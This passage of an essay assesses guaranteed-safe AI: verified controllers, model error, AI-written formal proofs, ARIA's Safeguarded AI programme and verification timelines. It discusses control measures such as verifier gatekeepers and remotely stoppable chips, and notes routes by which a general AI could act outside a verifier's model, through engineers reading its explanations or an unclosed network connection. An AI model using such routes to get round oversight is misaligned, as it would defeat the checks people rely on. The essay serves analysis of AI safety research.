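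Their remedy is to change the controller slowly. Each update can raise or lower the probability of any action only by a limited factor. With a limit of 10 per cent, an action taken 1 per cent of the time can rise to at most 1.1 per cent in one update, so it needs more than 40 updates to become the usual choice. New data can expose the model's mistake during that time. Under this restriction, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the gap between the controller's performance in the model and in the real task stays within a limit that depends on the model's prediction errors.

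The resulting algorithm matched or beat strong existing methods on 57 Atari games. These games are far larger than the tasks in the table. The Atari console had 128 bytes of working memory, so a game could in principle be in any of about 10³⁰⁸ states. But the guarantee is much weaker than a safety specification. It is only that a new controller will not do substantially worse than the old one, so if the old controller crashes once a week, the new one may do the same.

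*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining these lines of work. A foundation world model would be a general model that an agent could keep and reuse for new tasks. The agent would derive its rewards from a formal specification, verify its controller while it learns, and track where its model is reliable. When the agent met something new, a language model would write a small program describing the situation for a verifier to check.

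In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracked the model's reliability would mark the route as uncertified.

This is still a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and usually assume that the data will not change. Delgrange also notes that existing ways of verifying during training require an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, require full knowledge of its dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. The proposal would make learned models easier to trust, but verifying large ones would still take a lot of computation.

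### What model error does to the comparison

A certified bound holds only in the model. To bound the real risk, we have to add the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In the competition that probability is zero, because the equations define the system. Success on a benchmark therefore overstates what the same tool could guarantee about a real building or car.

Model error also makes very tight bounds less important. Suppose the model has a 0.001 chance of being badly wrong. Reducing the certified risk from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 then lowers the total risk only from 0.0011 to about 0.0010. The tools' difficulty with rare events would hardly matter without a much better model.

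Developers can reduce the damage from an inaccurate world model by checking it while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs of inaccuracy and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a similar test for critical machinery, in which a model must either predict the result of each action within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot. Both ideas need a safe fallback and enough warning to use it. A system controlling a water tower usually has both, since the tower empties over hours, but once an agent has sent an email, it is too late to switch to a fallback.

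### Whether narrow guarantees are enough

Advocates can reply that people want guarantees for particular uses, such as running a power grid or designing a clinical trial, which need a model of one field rather than of everything. Such a model may be feasible, but it can still be enormous. The examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give range from translating code and allocating computers in a data centre to diagnosing disease, which they say requires a model of the human body.

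The clinical trial shows that the size of the world model depends heavily on the specification. Suppose eight patients take part, and a computer picks four of them at random to receive a drug. There are 70 possible choices. If the drug has no effect on anyone, the chance that the four treated patients are the four who recover best is 1 in 70, or 1.4 per cent (ignoring ties). This holds whatever is happening in the patients' bodies, because the calculation relies only on the computer's random choice. The world model therefore needs almost no biology to guarantee against mistaking a useless drug for an effective one, but it needs a great deal to guarantee that the drug will not hurt the patients.

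A power grid lies between the two. Its physics is well understood, but Ghosh notes that a few thousand measurements have to represent the state of a continental network. The most informative data come from faults and near-failures, which operators try to avoid. Records of normal operation can also mislead. If operators always reduce the load when a line overheats, a model trained on their records may predict that hot lines cool on their own.

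Engineers have nevertheless built small models with certified errors for some real machinery. Ghosh describes a method from the early 2010s for cooling data centres. It summarised readings from about 100 points as a few temperature patterns, predicted how these would respond to the cooling units, and calculated a limit on the error before anyone relied on the prediction. The method controlled the cooling in a research facility. Ghosh argues that the main obstacle for learned models in power, heating and process control is their lack of certified predictions, rather than their accuracy. But the certified predictions in this line of work reached only seconds ahead, and engineers had to recalibrate the models for every site.

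The usual objection is that narrow guarantees no longer address general AI, which was the original reason for wanting guarantees. A developer could verify a thousand grid controllers and still release an unverified agent that writes emails and code. The commenter who accused advocates of switching between the two cases made a reasonable criticism, since a feasible model of the grid is not evidence that a model of society is feasible.

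Advocates have a way to keep the world model small in some cases. In the design that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the AI system's output takes effect only after the verifier approves it, and the verifier checks the output regardless of how the system produced it. A general AI could therefore design a grid controller, and the world model would have to cover only the grid. This works if the design is the AI system's only way of affecting the world. The system might also act through engineers who read its explanations, or through a network connection that someone forgot to close, and the model of the grid would not cover either. The controller must also be simple enough to verify, which a general AI's own neural network would not be.

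Some narrow guarantees apply directly to general AI because they concern its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably stop on a remote signal, run only in approved places or expire after a set time. They expect such measures may be feasible even if the more ambitious parts of the proposal are not. The world model would have to describe the chip and ways of tampering with it, but not society. The guarantee would also be modest, because a chip that provably stops on command limits how long an AI system can do harm only if someone notices the harm and sends the signal.

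Narrow guarantees would therefore let people use general AI safely for certain tasks and give them some control over the machines it runs on. They would not show that an agent with open access to the internet is safe. The benchmarks are a useful comparison for a grid, because engineers can count its variables and check whether its parts can be treated separately. They can't yet be compared with an open-ended agent in this way, because nobody can say which variables to count.

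## Whether AI-written models and proofs would arrive in time

The systems that tools certify in the stochastic competition have not visibly grown since 2018, but that record comes from small teams of experts. It could be a poor guide to the next few years if AI takes over much of their work. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs far longer than the landmark proofs people had written by hand. The largest AI-written proofs concern mathematics and software, where the statement to prove is exact and nothing is random. Guaranteed-safe AI also needs models of the physical world, and there is much less evidence that AI is speeding up the work of building them.

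### What AI has proved

Proofs about software used to take years of expert labour. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals issued by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites seL4 and CompCert as examples. The table adds two results from 2026 in which AI did much of the work.

| Project | Size of the effort | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, the core of an operating system | About 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code | The code follows its specification |
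| CompCert, a compiler | Six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof | Compiled programs behave like their source code |
| 123 open-source libraries | 180 million lines of proof | 239 entry points do not crash |
| The Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million lines | One mathematical statement |

The library proofs come from the AI developer Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the work went roughly as follows:

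1. Start from an existing fuzz test, a small program that feeds many inputs to a library and watches for crashes.
2. Have Claude turn the test into a mathematical statement about every permitted input.
3. Have Claude write a proof that the machine code satisfies the statement.
4. Check the proof with a separate program, Rocq.
5. If the code has a bug, have Claude repair it and prove the new version.

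One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. That input contains more than 500 million bits, and a proof has to hold for every combination of them. This is good evidence for the advocates' view that size alone does not prevent verification, because a program handles its input in loops and one argument can cover every pass through a loop.

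But the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An image decoder that produced only black images could pass unless the test included an assertion about the image. The seL4 proof is more demanding because it establishes what the code does, so line counts overstate the progress since then.

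AI also does worse when it must write the program as well as the proof. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which Sergiu Bursuc and others gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of each proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of the difference. These figures predate the 2026 results and are likely out of date.

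The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it in Lean that he had found with Claude's help. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

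Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the proof. Checking the proof did not require understanding it, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can rely on proofs from AI systems they don't trust.

But experts had already written the hypothesis in Lean and vetted the wording, so the checkers only had to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A verifier of guaranteed-safe AI would lack this advantage, because there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI agent not to cause serious harm.

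### From programs to random systems

AI in a broad sense already finds certificates for random systems, since the supermartingale certificates of Badings and colleagues are trained neural networks. ARIA is funding more work of this kind. Its project list, *Safeguarded AI*, includes Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a language for specifying behaviour over time. These methods are specialised, so their progress does not show how well a general AI model could write certificates on the scale of the library proofs.

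A general AI model could help most with steps that take insight but are easy to check. One such step is model reduction, which SySCoRe used to shrink the seven-variable building model to two variables. An AI system could try thousands of reductions, along with changes of coordinates and ways to divide a network into parts, and a checker would reject any that failed.

AI could also write better verification software. But on a grid with ten cells per axis, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by ten, so even another 70-fold speedup, like IntervalMDP.jl's over IMPaCT, would not be enough to handle two more variables in the same time.

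Writing more proofs helps little when a problem has no useful structure. If a proof needs one line for each cell of a grid that divides each variable into ten, the 180 million lines that Claude wrote would cover at most eight variables. A proof a thousand times as long would cover eleven.

Noise also removes part of software's advantage. To prove that a loop never crashes, it is enough to find a property that every pass preserves, and the argument then holds for any number of passes. A system under Gaussian noise usually has some chance of failure at each step, and a verifier has to show that these chances stay small when they add up. A certificate with a short formula can do this, and AI can search for one much faster than people can, but the system may not have one that gives a useful bound.

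### What AI may not speed up

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon determines how long the project takes. Suppose proofs take 60 per cent of the time needed for a guarantee, and modelling, measurement and review take the rest. If AI makes the proofs 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the project becomes only about 2.5 times faster.

Even if AI wrote the models and proofs, the size of the computation and the need for data from the physical world would still be obstacles. In the water network, it would take about 3,000 days of records to show that a surge in demand has a daily probability below one in a thousand. An AI system could not collect those records any faster from one town. It could combine 30 days of data from each of 100 similar towns, but someone would have to judge how similar the towns are. A heatwave might also affect all 100 towns at once, in which case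 the records would contain much less information than 3,000 independent days.

Some modelling knowledge has never been written down. One ARIA-funded team that wants to apply AI to pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals in the field and built a library of mathematical models. AI could conduct such interviews and draft the equations, but the professionals would still have to find time to answer questions and correct the drafts.

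Judging whether a model or specification is right may be the most important bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked its AI model Claude Mythos 5 to rediscover 21 known software bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. Using informal proofs of correctness, Claude found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

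That gap is narrowing. In a related test, the models had to infer the rules while reviewing code. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of the increase, because the newer models could recall many of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found none, one and five respectively. So AI is getting better at working out what programmers intended, and Dickson's view that it will help little with specifications now looks too pessimistic for software.

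Software at least comes with code, comments and tests that show what its developers wanted. But without measurements, more reasoning cannot settle whether the equations in a model of the physical world match reality.

A proof can miss a mismatch even between exactly defined objects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a given reply. In its developers' test on a model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a reply of about 1,000 words or word fragments took 17 seconds. The developers do not promise that the system's paper, Lean protocol and running code agree, and someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand.

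FlashProve proves only that a particular model carried out one computation. A safety guarantee would have to cover everything the model might do in any situation, which is a much larger task, so FlashProve doesn't answer Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objection that language models are too large to verify.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme that started in mid-2024. David Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, designed it and was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only after a check against a mathematical model:

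1. AI systems help scientists write a model of the application and a safety specification, and people audit every change.
2. A training process produces a controller that is simple enough to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the probability of harm is below an agreed limit.
4. If a small, trusted program accepts the proof, the controller goes into use.

One example of a specification is that the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

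Dalrymple wanted at least one convincing demonstration in a field such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. The criteria excluded problems that scientists did not understand well or could not measure in enough detail, and favoured problems that came in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods. The demonstration would therefore have avoided the hardest modelling problems, but it could have shown how verification scales on a realistic task, which the competition has never measured properly.

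Dalrymple's larger aim was to persuade governments and companies that they could restrict powerful AI to such systems and still gain more than 5 per cent of its potential economic value. The restriction would last until verified AI could defend society well enough against dangerous AI, and that point had to come in less than 15 years. Dalrymple used a simple model of the players' incentives to argue that, under these conditions, agreement would be in everyone's interest.

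ARIA dropped much of this plan within two years. It had intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning research, and had already funded teams to prepare proposals. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped the competition for that money. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because commercial development would probably soon supply many of the same abilities. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no team would win the award.

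ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications but let existing projects finish. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved the assumption wrong.

Nora Ammann, who had defended guaranteed-safe AI against its critics, took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a new plan:

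| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| The £18 million | A dedicated machine-learning team | Tools for writing, storing and checking models and proofs |
| First applications | Physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Political aim | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to harm |
| Source of AI ability | Specially trained models | Commercial models as they improve |

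Ammann changed the political aim because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper seemed less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Physical systems remain on its list of later applications, but only if the tools mature enough.

Cybersecurity suits the programme partly because, according to Dalrymple, results come faster in information technology and shorter timelines made speed more important. ARIA also argues that attacks on code are a bounded problem. If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker who can only send it data has no flaw to exploit. By late 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

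The cybersecurity call acknowledges that the proofs will have gaps. A specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and assumptions about the rest of the system may fail. ARIA therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack each verified component for a week in every eight-week cycle. The underlying hardware often lacks a formal specification too. Manufacturers usually describe the behaviour of a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and ambiguities are discovered when two implementations behave differently.

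Ammann considers neural certificates promising for systems with neural controllers because, in principle, checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding it. This is not yet true of the methods for stochastic systems that Badings and colleagues improved, since their verifier still has to cover the state space with cells. The new tools would make certificates easier to store, reuse and repair, but the verifier would still have to cover the state space.

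The change of plan gives some support to both sides. ARIA stopped paying for AI that could write proofs because it expected to get such AI anyway, as the advocates had predicted, and the library proofs suggest the decision was sound. But the programme also moved from physical systems to software, where the modelling problem is smallest. Its director no longer expects the world to adopt the original proposal in time, which supports the sceptics on timing.

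The cancellation is weak evidence about whether stochastic verification can scale, because ARIA did not report that any attempt had failed. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if a team had tried to verify a realistic grid and got only vacuous bounds. The cancelled phase might have produced such a result, or a success that helped the advocates. A successful verified firewall in 2027 would be little evidence either way, because a firewall's behaviour does not depend on weather, demand or human bodies in the way that a grid's or a clinical trial's does.

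### How fast verification would have to improve

The time available depends on the forecast and the milestone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition of general AI and assuming it arrives before 2100. All of these forecasts predate the Riemann proof, so some forecasters may have shortened their timelines since.

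To compare these dates with progress in verification, suppose that tools can now certify systems with seven interacting variables, which is generous. Suppose also that they use grids with ten cells per axis and that the work is proportional to the number of cells. We can then set two goals:

- **One connected system:** certify 14 variables that all interact, which takes 10 million times as much computation.
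- **Many separate parts:** certify 1,000 parts with seven variables each, which takes 1,000 times as much.

The table shows how much effective computation would have to grow each year from the start of 2027. Effective computation grows with faster hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms.

| Deadline | Basis for the date | One connected system | Many separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of ARIA's programme | 10 million times | 1,000 times |
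| March 2028 | OpenAI's target | 400,000 times a year | 250 times a year |
| October 2032 | Metaculus | 16 times a year | 3.3 times a year |
| Early 2039 | Dalrymple's 15-year limit | 3.8 times a year | 1.8 times a year |
| Mid-2050 | Median expert | 2 times a year | 1.3 times a year |

If effective computation grew fivefold a year, tools would reach the goal for separate parts in early 2031 and the goal for one connected system around the start of 2037. Verification could then be ready before the Metaculus date for systems that split into parts, but would come about four years after it for a connected system. Neither would be ready by March 2028, though both would be ready in time on a median expert's timeline.

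If AI improved algorithms enough to make every tool 70 times faster at once, the growth required for the connected system by October 2032 would fall only from 16 times a year to slightly less than eight. To meet the 2028 date, AI would have to avoid the grid altogether, for example by finding a good certificate or dividing the system into parts.

The goals are also modest. Fourteen variables might be enough for a small part of a grid or a factory, but a continental grid needs a few thousand measurements to describe its state. The 1,000 parts could represent a larger system only if they influenced one another weakly, and each part would need a much lower probability of failure than the whole system. We cannot calculate a growth rate for an open-ended agent because nobody knows how many variables its world model would need.

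The calculation also leaves out the time people need to accept a result. Two days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A regulator who also took two years to approve a world model from 2027 would miss OpenAI's date.

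If AI progress makes the deadline early, it may also make verification faster, since an AI system that could automate research by 2028 could also work on certificates and models. The date matters less than whether AI becomes good at building trustworthy models before it becomes dangerous. The evidence from cybersecurity, the first field where we can compare the two, is not encouraging. ARIA's call cites a report from April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic published the library proofs six months later, and they cover only a small fraction of the software an attacker could target.
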